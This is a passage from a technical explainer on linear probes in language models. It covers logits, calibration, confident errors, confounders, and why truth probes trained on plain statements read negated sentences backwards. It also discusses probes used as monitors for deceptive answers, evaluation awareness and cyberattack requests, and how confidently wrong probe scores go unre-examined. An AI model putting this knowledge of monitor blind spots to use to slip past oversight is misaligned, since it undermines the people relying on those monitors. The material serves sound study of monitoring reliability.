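# Confidently Wrong Probe Predictions: What High-Confidence Errors Show About the Limits of Linear Probes

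## What does a linear probe measure, and what does its confidence mean?

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal numbers to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is true. Training sets how much weight the probe gives each number and leaves the network unchanged. If the probe then predicts the property well on new sentences, the numbers contain information about the property that a weighted sum can extract.

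Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" in this sense in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In one of the image classifiers they studied, ResNet-50, probe error on new images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point they measured. Later layers cannot contain more information about an image than the image itself, but they arrange it so that a linear classifier can separate the categories more accurately. So a linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can read a property from a layer, and a failed probe does not show that the information is absent.

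Similar methods already existed for language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the field, traces them to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Those studies used probes to learn what a network encodes. Much current work uses them as monitors, partly because they take little extra compute, since the network computes its internal numbers anyway. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* applies them to deceptive answers, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) to signs that a model recognises a test as a test, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) to conversations where a lot is at stake for the user. Google DeepMind runs probes in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready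 Probes For Gemini*, 2026). *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for live servers that lets a probe stop an answer halfway through. In uses like these, somebody acts on the probe's score, so it matters what the score means.

### From a sentence to a probability

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses the example sentence "The city of Paris is in France." A language model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sentence has roughly one token per word and one for the full stop, eight in all. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector of numbers for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study's main model, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. The sentence therefore produces 256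 activations, and whoever builds the probe has to choose among them.

Most truth probes use the activation at the final token. In these models, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the activation at "Paris" is the same whether the sentence goes on to name France or Japan. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested the choice of token in *The Geometry of Truth*. They saved a model's activations on a prompt ending with a true statement about Toronto. Then they changed "Toronto" to "Chicago", which made the statement false, and ran the model again, swapping in the saved activations one at a time. Some swaps moved the model's output towards "TRUE". One group of activations with this effect was at the statement's last word and full stop, where a summary of the whole sentence could plausibly be.

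There is less agreement about which layer to probe. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues got nearly perfect results on simple city statements from layer 4 onwards, but for arithmetic the signal appeared in much later layers.

Call the chosen activation h. The most common linear probe, logistic regression, has one weight for each entry of h, collected in a vector w, plus a single number b called the bias:

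z = w·h + b

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each of the 4,096 entries of h by its weight and adds up the results. The raw score z is the logit, and the sigmoid function converts it into p, the probability that the statement is true. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and 4.6 gives 0.99. The probe's confidence is the probability of whichever label it predicts, the larger of p and 1 − p. If the Paris sentence scores 3, the probe predicts "true" with confidence 0.95. If "The city of Paris is in Japan." scores −3, the probability of "true" is 0.05, so the probe predicts "false", again with confidence 0.95. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels of the training statements as probable as possible on average.

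Geometrically, the logit z is the signed distance of h from the flat boundary in activation space where z = 0, multiplied by the length of w. High confidence means that the activation lies far to one side of this boundary. The formula doesn't measure whether the input resembles the training statements or how often the probe has been right about similar inputs.

A second kind of linear probe, the difference-of-means probe, needs no iterative fitting. It averages the activations of the true statements and those of the false ones, and its direction is the vector from the false average to the true average. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe and prefer it because logistic regression can miss the truth direction. If another feature varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its own direction to cancel the interference.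 This helps it classify those data but moves it away from the truth direction. Subtracting the averages avoids the tilt. The tilt is useful when the test data come from the same source as the training data, so in that case they restore it by multiplying the mass-mean direction by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix.

The probabilities from a difference-of-means probe also depend on how its direction is scaled. Marks and Tegmark feed the raw projection into the sigmoid. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, first divide the direction by its length. Both versions rank any set of statements in the same order, but the sigmoid would turn their scores into different probabilities.

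### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, and it depends on the threshold used to separate true from false, usually p = 0.5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores above a randomly drawn false one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 1 means every true statement scores above every false one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

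An AUROC near 0 means that nearly every pair comes out in the wrong order, so the probe separates the two classes as cleanly as one with an AUROC near 1 but has the labels backwards. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements and tested them on versions containing "not", the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10.

Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves. In the standard illustration, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

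ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Say 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 28 are right, an accuracy of 0.70. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A probe can have a perfect AUROC and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a probe gives every true statement a score of 0.99 and every false one 0.97. Its AUROC is 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. But at a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy on a balanced set is 50%, and it labels every false statement true with a score of 0.97. Conversely, *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a probe that always outputs the overall success rate may be perfectly calibrated even though it can't tell any two cases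 apart.

Mishra and colleagues provide the clearest measurements for truth probes. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.775 on new textbook items and about 0.095 lower in the other styles, so the probes still ranked answers fairly well. Their probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.341, when 0.05 is the conventional threshold for good calibration. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patient language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text. They chose each cutoff on the same 200 items they scored, so the exact values are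 noisy, but no single cutoff would work for all four styles.

Platt scaling, a common correction for miscalibration, fits two numbers on held-out data to scale and shift the logits before the sigmoid. If the scale is positive, the predictions keep their order. In this study, Platt scaling lowered the mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, and one of the 16 combinations of model and style fell below 0.05. With about 100 test items spread over ten bins, part of the remaining error is probably sampling noise, but the original 0.341 is too large for noise to explain.

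Linear probes can be well calibrated, though. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.010 or less on every subset of the benchmark it used. Miscalibrated probes can also err in either direction, and those in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* mostly gave probabilities that were too low.

A probe can have a low ECE even if its errors are concentrated in one kind of input, because ECE averages over all the predictions in a bin. A probe that makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.95 and gets 950 right is calibrated at that level, even if all 50 errors fall on sentences containing "not".

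### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong prediction that a probe makes with confidence above a set threshold, such as 0.95 or 0.99. The threshold is fixed before anyone looks at the errors, because someone who reads them first can nearly always find a cutoff at which they seem to form a pattern. Kramár and colleagues take care with a related choice, the decision threshold, by setting it on validation data that differ in kind from their test data.

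Many studies inspect a probe's most confident errors without setting a threshold. Mishra and colleagues, for example, ranked the errors of one probe and read the top eight in each direction for each writing style. Ranking is a sensible way to look for patterns, but the top-ranked errors can still have moderate probabilities. In this study, the top errors were extreme. On a statistics question about p-values, the probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, so neither counted as a confident error at a threshold of 0.95, though both predictions were still wrong. A count of confident errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the probabilities were recalibrated first.

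Confident errors matter in practice because of how people combine probes with slower checks. In one design that Kramár and colleagues tested, the system accepts the probe's verdict at very high and very low scores and passes only the middling cases, about 8% of them, to a language model. That saves a great deal of computing and lowers the overall error rate. It also means that nothing re-examines a confident error. (The probe they selected for this is a more elaborate, nonlinear one, but the same would hold for a linear probe.)

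Probe confidence is easy to confuse with the language model's own confidence, the subject of much of the literature on "confidently wrong" models. Guo and colleagues, for instance, studied the probabilities that networks assign to their own outputs. There are several ways to measure a language model's confidence. One is to ask the model whether an answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, a measure known as P(True). Another is to compute entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

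These quantities only sometimes agree with a probe. In the medical study, P(True) ranked answers about as well as the probe on the two larger models and slightly worse on the two smaller ones. Entropy on Llama-3-8B did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.46. A probe can be almost certain that a statement is false while the model, when asked whether it is true, puts most of its probability on "Yes". From here on, "confidence" means the probe's confidence unless stated otherwise.

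### Three claims about a property

People often justify linear probes by the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which they summarise as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers all features a network uses, and a weak version, which covers some. Known exceptions, such as days of the week that lie on a circle, count against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the exception. Lee and colleagues propose testing the claim for one feature at a time, in a specified model, location and range of inputs. Even then, the statement that a model "represents truth linearly" can mean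 three different things.

**The property is linearly decodable.** This means that some w and b exist which predict the property on new examples to within a stated error. The examples must be new because, with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training statements, some boundary will almost always fit the training labels, even random ones. Success on new examples can also mislead. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 71.2% right, compared with 97.2% on real parts of speech. A nonlinear probe got 92.8% and 97.3%, so its success on the real task revealed much less about ELMo. The comparison is more favourable for truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording does little better than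 chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. Decodability requires only that some suitable w exists, so one trained probe that fails on negated sentences does not refute it, since another w might handle both affirmative and negated sentences.

**The network stores the property as a direction.** This claim needs more evidence, because a probe can succeed by detecting something else that correlates with the label. Marks and Tegmark give the example of "close association". Paris is more closely associated with France than with Japan, so a direction for association would separate true city statements from false ones without encoding truth. To support the stronger claim, the same direction should still separate true statements from false ones when association doesn't match truth.

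Ordinary probing results don't establish that the network uses the probe's direction, since the probe's training never involves the network's own task. Belinkov regards this gap as a main limitation of the method. Researchers can test whether the network uses the direction by changing the activation along it and seeing whether the output changes to match. Marks and Tegmark did this and got models to treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. Difference-of-means directions had more effect on the output than logistic regression directions, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate.

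## Why can a linear probe be almost certain and still wrong?

A confident error is a large logit with the wrong sign. The logit z = w·h + b can be large because the activation h lies far from the boundary or because the weight vector w is long. Its sign is wrong when the direction of w doesn't track the property for that input. The length of w depends mostly on the number of training examples and how training limited its growth, while its direction depends on what those examples had in common. A probe's w can therefore be too long, point in the wrong direction, or both.

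### Distance is not familiarity

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 entries, but the probe's logit depends only on the activation's position along one direction, w. Differences along the 4,095 perpendicular directions have no effect. Text in another language or a line of computer code can therefore differ from every training statement in thousands of ways and still get the same probability as an ordinary statement at the same point along w.

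Moving an activation along the probe's weight vector w changes the logit. Suppose true training statements have logits around 3, false ones have logits around −3, and all of them fall between −6 and 6. A new input with a logit of 12 gets a probability of 0.999994 of being true, even though the probe was trained on nothing like it.

This extrapolation is correct if the activations of true and false statements form two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of the same shape. The log-odds that a point belongs to the "true" cloud then rise linearly with its position along a suitable w, and a point at 12 is almost certainly true, provided it came from one of the two clouds. If it came from somewhere else, the probability of 0.999994 doesn't apply, because it assumes the point belongs to one of them. Measuring how far the point lies from the nearest training activations could reveal the problem, but the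 logit doesn't include that distance.

### Why training lengthens w

Multiplying w and b by ten doesn't change the sign or ranking of the logits, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same, but it pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1. If an error had a logit of 1, its logit becomes 10 and its confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.99995.

Suppose a probe makes 100 predictions, 90 right and 10 wrong, all with logits of 1 or −1. Its confidence is 0.73 and its accuracy is 0.90, so it is underconfident. If the weight vector w were about 2.2 times as long, the confidence would be 0.90 and the probe would be calibrated. At ten times the length, the confidence would exceed the 0.99 threshold and all ten errors would count as confident errors, although the probe would distinguish true from false exactly as well as before.

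Training errors normally keep w from growing indefinitely. Each error adds more to the loss as w gets longer, so at some length this increase outweighs the reduction from correct predictions. If w separates the training data perfectly, there are no errors, and making w longer always lowers the loss.

Perfect separation is easy in high dimensions. In a plane, a straight line can separate any three points that don't lie on one line, however they are labelled. No line can separate the four corners of a square if opposite corners share a label. In general, a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling, provided the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). Mishra and colleagues trained their medical probes on 800 examples, and the activations had between 2,304 and 4,096 entries, so a boundary existed for any labelling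 unless the activations happened to line up in some special way. When they shuffled the labels and retrained, the AUROC on new items averaged 0.488, about chance, so a probe can fit its training data without having learned anything.

Separation is guaranteed up to d + 1 examples and often remains possible well beyond that. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, give the threshold for independent Gaussian features. If the labels are coin flips, a separating boundary almost certainly exists when there are fewer than two examples per dimension, or fewer than 8,192 examples for 4,096 dimensions. If the features predict the labels, separation is possible with even more examples. Real activations are correlated, so the exact threshold will differ.

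What gradient descent does with separable data is known precisely. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression without a bias term or any penalty on large weights. They proved that after t steps

w(t) ≈ ŵ log t

up to a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. Here ŵ is the maximum-margin vector, whose boundary leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. The direction of w settles down while its length grows without limit. *Maximum margin* enters because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its logit grows. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, still contribute, and w becomes a weighted sum of them.

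*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, describes late training as lengthening w while slowly rotating it. The length grows only logarithmically, but that is enough to make the probe nearly certain. ŵ is scaled to give a logit of 1 to the support vectors, which are the training examples about which the probe is least certain. After 1,000 steps, even their logits are about log 1,000 = 6.9, give or take the remainder, and a logit of 6.9 means a probability of 0.999.

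Soudry and colleagues point out that if the maximum-margin vector misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises without limit, though accuracy may still be improving. They observed the same pattern in an image classifier, which made fewer mistakes as training continued but incurred more loss on those that remained. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

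Many probes are trained with an L2 penalty, which keeps w from growing without limit by adding its squared length to the loss. The penalty limits the logits less when the activations are larger. If every activation were ten times larger, a w one tenth as long would produce the same logits with a hundredth of the penalty. The medical probes had a standard L2 penalty, but their mean ECE was still 0.231 on new items in the textbook style they were trained on. For some combinations of model and writing style, nearly all the probabilities were at one extreme.

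### Overconfidence when the model is correct

If the training data aren't separable and the true probability is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the activation's entries, logistic regression has the right model and a finite solution. Textbook theory predicts approximately unbiased weights in this case, but it assumes far more examples than dimensions.

Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent features, or five examples per feature, which satisfies a common rule of thumb. The true logits had a variance of 5, so most true probabilities lay between 0.01 and 0.99. The fitted weights were centred on 1.499 times their true values, compared with 1.168 times with ten examples per feature. They also scattered around those centres, which adds noise to every logit. The figures in the paper imply that, with five examples per feature, this noise has a standard deviation of about 2.1.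 About one in six inputs with a true probability of exactly one half would therefore get a confidence above 0.95.

In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression is always overconfident when the inputs are Gaussian, the logistic model is correct, there is no penalty, and the number of examples n and dimensions d grow together with d/n fixed and small. For every predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1, the true frequency is lower than p by roughly a constant times d/n, where the constant depends on p. Part of the gap arises because the fitted weight vector w is too long, and the rest because w points at a slight angle to the correct direction. Because of this angle, inputs with the same fitted logit can have different true probabilities, and averaging over them brings the true frequency closer to one half.

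Their formula for the gap makes it possible to translate Sur and Candès's figures into calibration:

| Examples per dimension | Inflation of the weights | True frequency when the stated probability is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.499 | about 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.168 | about 0.87 |

For activations with 4,096 entries, five examples per dimension means 20,480 training statements and ten means 40,960. A real probe probably needs fewer, since activations tend to vary mainly along fewer directions, and a penalty helps. Bai and colleagues expect an L2 penalty to generally reduce the error if it shortens w without turning it too far from the correct direction, though the penalty that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration. They also found overconfidence outside their assumptions, in logistic regression on 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. Overconfidence isn't universal,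 since they produced underconfidence by replacing the sigmoid with a specially designed curve, but only for stated probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

This kind of overconfidence affects every sort of input, including those that resemble the training data. It explains why a probe's errors can be too confident, but not why they cluster on one kind of sentence. For errors to cluster that way, w has to contain something other than the property.

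### How a confounder gets into w

Soudry and colleagues' result implies that, on separable data, w ends up as a weighted sum of training activations, with the sign of the false ones reversed. Any feature that the true training statements share and the false ones lack will add up in that sum, whether or not it has to do with truth.

Take the "close association" that worried Marks and Tegmark, and suppose that a network encodes both truth and association. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let c be +1 if the things it mentions are closely associated and −1 if they aren't. The network encodes truth with strength 1 along a direction u, and association with strength 2 along a perpendicular direction v:

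h = t u + 2c v

In the training data every true statement has c = +1 and every false one has c = −1. With the signs of the false ones reversed, every training activation equals u + 2v, so w points along u + 2v as well. Up to scale, the logit of any statement is then

z = t + 4c

Association is twice as strong as truth but contributes four times as much to the logit, because its strength is a factor in both w and h. The probe classifies every training statement correctly, with a logit of 5 or −5 and a confidence of 0.993. It does equally well on new statements of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal that four fifths of every logit comes from association. A difference-of-means probe has the same problem, since the two class averages also differ by a multiple of u + 2v.

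In this toy example, one counterexample would solve the problem. If the training set included a true statement with c = −1, the maximum-margin vector would point along u and put no weight on association. A few counterexamples are weak protection with real activations, which have thousands of other directions. A probe with more dimensions than examples can fit those few using features specific to them and still rely on the confounder for the rest.

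Showing that this happens in a particular probe is harder, because nobody has a list of everything that tracks the label. Mishra and colleagues' evidence is indirect but fairly good. They trained probes on one set of medical exam questions, MedQA, and applied them to two others. AUROC fell by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, where it ended between 0.52 and 0.60. Changes in medical specialty and writing style were together too small to explain the larger drop. Question format didn't explain it either, because rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the MedQA format left AUROC at 0.559, compared with 0.561 before. Having ruled these out, they attribute the drop to how the exam writers constructed the questions, most plausibly the wrong answers. If the wrong answers in MedQA have some recognisable quality that those in MedMCQA lack, a probe trained on MedQA would pick it up, but they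 didn't identify such a quality directly.

One of the most confident errors suggests that the probe may be tracking whether an answer is medically plausible rather than whether it is correct. A patient has worsening pain in the finger joints, and the wrong answer is that the immune system is attacking the cartilage. That would be a reasonable explanation for rheumatoid arthritis, but this patient has osteoarthritis. The probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000. A direction for "medically plausible" would produce this error, and it would also favour the right answer in most exam questions.

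### Shifted, reversed and mixed clusters

A confounder's effect on a group of inputs depends on how much the confounder varies within the group. The formula z = t + 4c alone can produce three patterns, which can be distinguished by AUROC within the group.

In a **shifted cluster**, true statements still score higher than false ones, but all the scores move to one side. This would happen in a group of well-known facts and popular myths, because both link closely associated things, so c is +1 throughout. In a **reversed cluster**, false statements score higher than true ones. This would happen in a group of obscure facts and popular myths, where c is −1 for the true statements and +1 for the false ones. In a **mixed cluster**, the scores don't depend on truth. This happens if the network doesn't encode truth along u for those statements and association is unrelated to truth. The logit is then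 4c, and true and false statements are equally likely to get 4 or −4.

| Group | Logits of true statements | Logits of false statements | AUROC | Errors at a cutoff of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 5 | −5 | 1 | none |
| Shifted | 5 | 3 | 1 | every false statement, at confidence 0.953 |
| Reversed | −3 | 3 | 0 | every statement, at confidence 0.953 |
| Mixed | 4 or −4 | 4 or −4 | 0.5 | half of each kind, at confidence 0.982 |

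A cutoff of 4 instead of 0 would correct every error in the shifted group, and swapping the labels would do the same in the reversed group. Neither change works in the mixed group, where only a different w could help, if any can.

With real data, the group must include all inputs with some shared structure, even those the probe got right. If it contains only errors, every true statement scores below every false one, and AUROC is 0 by construction. The group must also be large enough. With ten true and ten false statements and no signal, AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a value of 0.3 or 0.7 could be due to chance.

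Real clusters are rarely as clean as the ones in the table. The closest to a pure case is the city statements, where probes trained on plain statements ranked negated ones in reverse. In the medical probes, the scores shifted and also lost some of their order. On clinical notes, the Gemma-3-4B probe had an accuracy of 0.535 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.191. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, this means it labelled only 15 of the 200 as correct and rejected 89 of the 100 right ones. The Llama-3-8B probe labelled about 149 of the same 200 as correct. This change in writing style therefore lowered the scores in one model and raised them in the other. Even the best possible cutoff raised the Gemma probe's accuracy only to 0.615, compared with 0.715 on textbook prose.

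Calibration measured over all inputs can look good even when clusters of inputs are miscalibrated in opposite directions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built an artificial dataset with three groups whose true logits differed from the stated ones by −1, 0 and +1. The errors cancelled, so the stated probabilities looked almost perfectly calibrated over the whole dataset.

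### What temperature scaling can't change

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T:

p = sigmoid(z / T)

The chosen T makes the labels of held-out examples as probable as possible. A T above 1 corrects for excess length in w, so it is a sensible remedy for the weight growth and high-dimensional inflation described above. In the example with 90 right and 10 wrong predictions at logits of ±10, a T of about 4.55 shrinks the logits to ±2.2 and lowers the confidence to 0.90.

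Dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign, though, so every prediction stays the same. With T = 3, the logit for the false statements in the shifted cluster drops from 3 to 1. The probe still labels them true, but its confidence falls from 0.953 to 0.73. The ranking of the statements doesn't change either. If the errors fall below a threshold for confident errors, it is because confidence has dropped for every prediction, including the correct ones.

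Temperature scaling can't even fix calibration in a reversed cluster. A two-class probe's confidence is always at least 0.5. If the probe gets everything in the cluster wrong, its accuracy there is 0, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 0.5 at any temperature.

Platt scaling can change predictions because it adds a shift to the logits, but it adds the same shift for every input. A shift that helped the Gemma probe on clinical notes by raising its scores would worsen predictions for a group whose scores were already too high.

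### Measured calibration under distribution shift

The most thorough recent measurements come from satellite and aerial photographs, not language models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 16 frozen image encoders to recognise types of land and scenery in four datasets. They then tested the probes on images with synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur added at five levels of severity.

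On clean images the probes were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03 to 0.04 and a mean accuracy of 0.84, so the overconfidence that theory predicts in high dimensions needn't be large given a penalty and thousands of training images. With cloud at severity 3, mean accuracy fell to 0.34. Mean ECE rose to about 0.40 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and to 0.24 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. At severity 5, accuracy was 0.15 and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder. Motion blur did much less damage. Almost every probe erred towards overconfidence. Some of the wrong predictions were unavoidable because thick cloud hides the ground, but a calibrated probe's confidence would have fallen along with its accuracy.

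Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature T on 400 clean images, as a developer would have to do before knowing what images the probe will receive. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 in the first group and from 0.241 to 0.251 in the second. The probes were already calibrated on clean images, so T had no miscalibration to correct when it was fitted.

They also measured how far each corrupted image's activation had moved from its clean version. Confidence barely fell as this distance grew, with a correlation of about −0.17 for encoders pretrained on everyday photographs and −0.07 for those pretrained on satellite or aerial images. It should have fallen sharply if it reflected familiarity. On average, 9.9% of test images were misclassified with confidence above 0.9 and had activations that moved further than the median. Refusing to answer the least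 confident 10% of cases therefore hardly improved accuracy under severe corruption. A Gaussian-process probe, which averages over many plausible weight vectors instead of relying on one, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but its ECE on clean images was about three times as high.

Distance along w can't be the whole explanation, because the encoders whose activations changed *least* in overall arrangement under corruption tended to be the most overconfident. A logit can also stay as large as it was because the activation barely responds to the cloud. The pattern is a correlation across 15 encoders, and there is an exception. Panopticon's activations changed little, but it was the least prone to confident errors.

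Evidence closer to language models is more mixed. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) probed video question-answering models for whether the footage so far contains the evidence needed to answer. A probe trained without one family of benchmarks still ranked that family's cases informatively. They measured this with AUROC, which can remain stable while the probabilities become inaccurate, as it largely did when the medical probes were tested on new writing styles. For text, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for a model's chance of answering correctly transfer reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

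## Why do probes trained on plain statements read negated ones backwards?

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, though both mention the same city and country. Many probes trained only on affirmative sentences do well on new affirmative sentences but score true negated sentences below false ones. This is the best-documented reversed cluster, and its cause is fairly well understood. True affirmative city statements pair a city with a country it is closely associated with, while in negated statements the same pairing makes the sentence false. Some layers represent this association more strongly than truth, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can learn to detect the association instead.

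### Early failures on negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) made the problem widely known in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell had described earlier that year, using LLaMA-30b, which has 60 layers. The probe was a small neural network with four layers, so it wasn't linear. They trained it on affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on a topic it had not seen.

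The probes got 81–83% of scientific facts right, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56% when the statements were negated. About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six results on negations were worse than guessing.

Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test easier by adding the affirmative versions of the test facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general cases.

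A clean reversal would have brought accuracy close to 0, well below their figures. A result of 37% could also come from a partly reversed ranking combined with a shift of all the scores to one side. But the figures still gave a reason to ask what the other feature was.

### Truth and association

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called cities, which has about 1,500 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France," and another called neg_cities, which has the same statements with "not" inserted. They measured the correlation between the truth of the statements and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to their text. It was 0.85 on cities and −0.63 on neg_cities. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, it was 0.95, and −0.89 once they were negated. The correlation turns negative because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France.

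A probe that tracked probable text would therefore look like a truth probe on plain statements and fail on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark deliberately trained such a probe on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. It was accurate on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where the more probable statements tend to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so the network must encode something about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

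Marks and Tegmark also plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations to find the axis that separated true from false statements in each dataset. In early layers, the axes for cities and neg_cities pointed in opposite directions. They then became roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements also separated in opposite directions in this model, so the effect isn't limited to the word "not". In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggested that early layers encode something like close association, and that later layers compute a more abstract feature that fits both kinds of sentence.

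### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this picture into an equation. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let p be the statement's polarity, +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. They approximated each activation as

h = μ + t G + t p P

where μ is the average activation for the topic. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

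G and P were estimated by least squares from LLaMA3-8B's activations at layer 12, using statements on five topics, and tested on a sixth. Classifying by G worked well on both affirmative and negated statements. P alone was accurate on affirmative statements but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones. The same two-dimensional structure appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along G but not along P because they have no polarity in this sense.

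The product tp is the truth value of the sentence with "not" removed. "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true (t = +1) and negated (p = −1), so tp is −1, the value for the false statement "The city of Paris is in Japan." For city statements, tp is therefore whether the city and country belong together, which is the association that Marks and Tegmark described. A network could plausibly compute this before it takes the "not" into account.

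### A worked example

Suppose a probe trained on affirmative statements ends up with the logit

z = 4tp + 2t

This has the same form as the confounder example z = t + 4c, with tp as the confounder. p is always 1 on affirmative statements, so the logit is 6t.

| Statement | t | p | Logit | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −6 | 0.002 |
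| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The probe labels the true negated sentence false and the false one true, each with 88% confidence. Its AUROC on negated sentences is 0.

No number of affirmative training statements could have prevented this error. The logits 6t, 6tp and 4tp + 2t are identical on every affirmative statement, so they have the same training loss and the same accuracy on held-out affirmative statements. They differ only on negated statements, where a true one gives 6, −6 and −2.

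What does decide the mixture is how strongly the network encodes each part. For affirmative statements, Bürger and colleagues' equation reduces to μ ± (G + P), so a difference-of-means probe points along G + P. Negated statements lie at μ ± (G − P), where μ may differ. Leaving out the constant, which moves all negated statements together, the logit of a negated statement is proportional to

t (G + P)·(G − P) = t (|G|² − |P|²)

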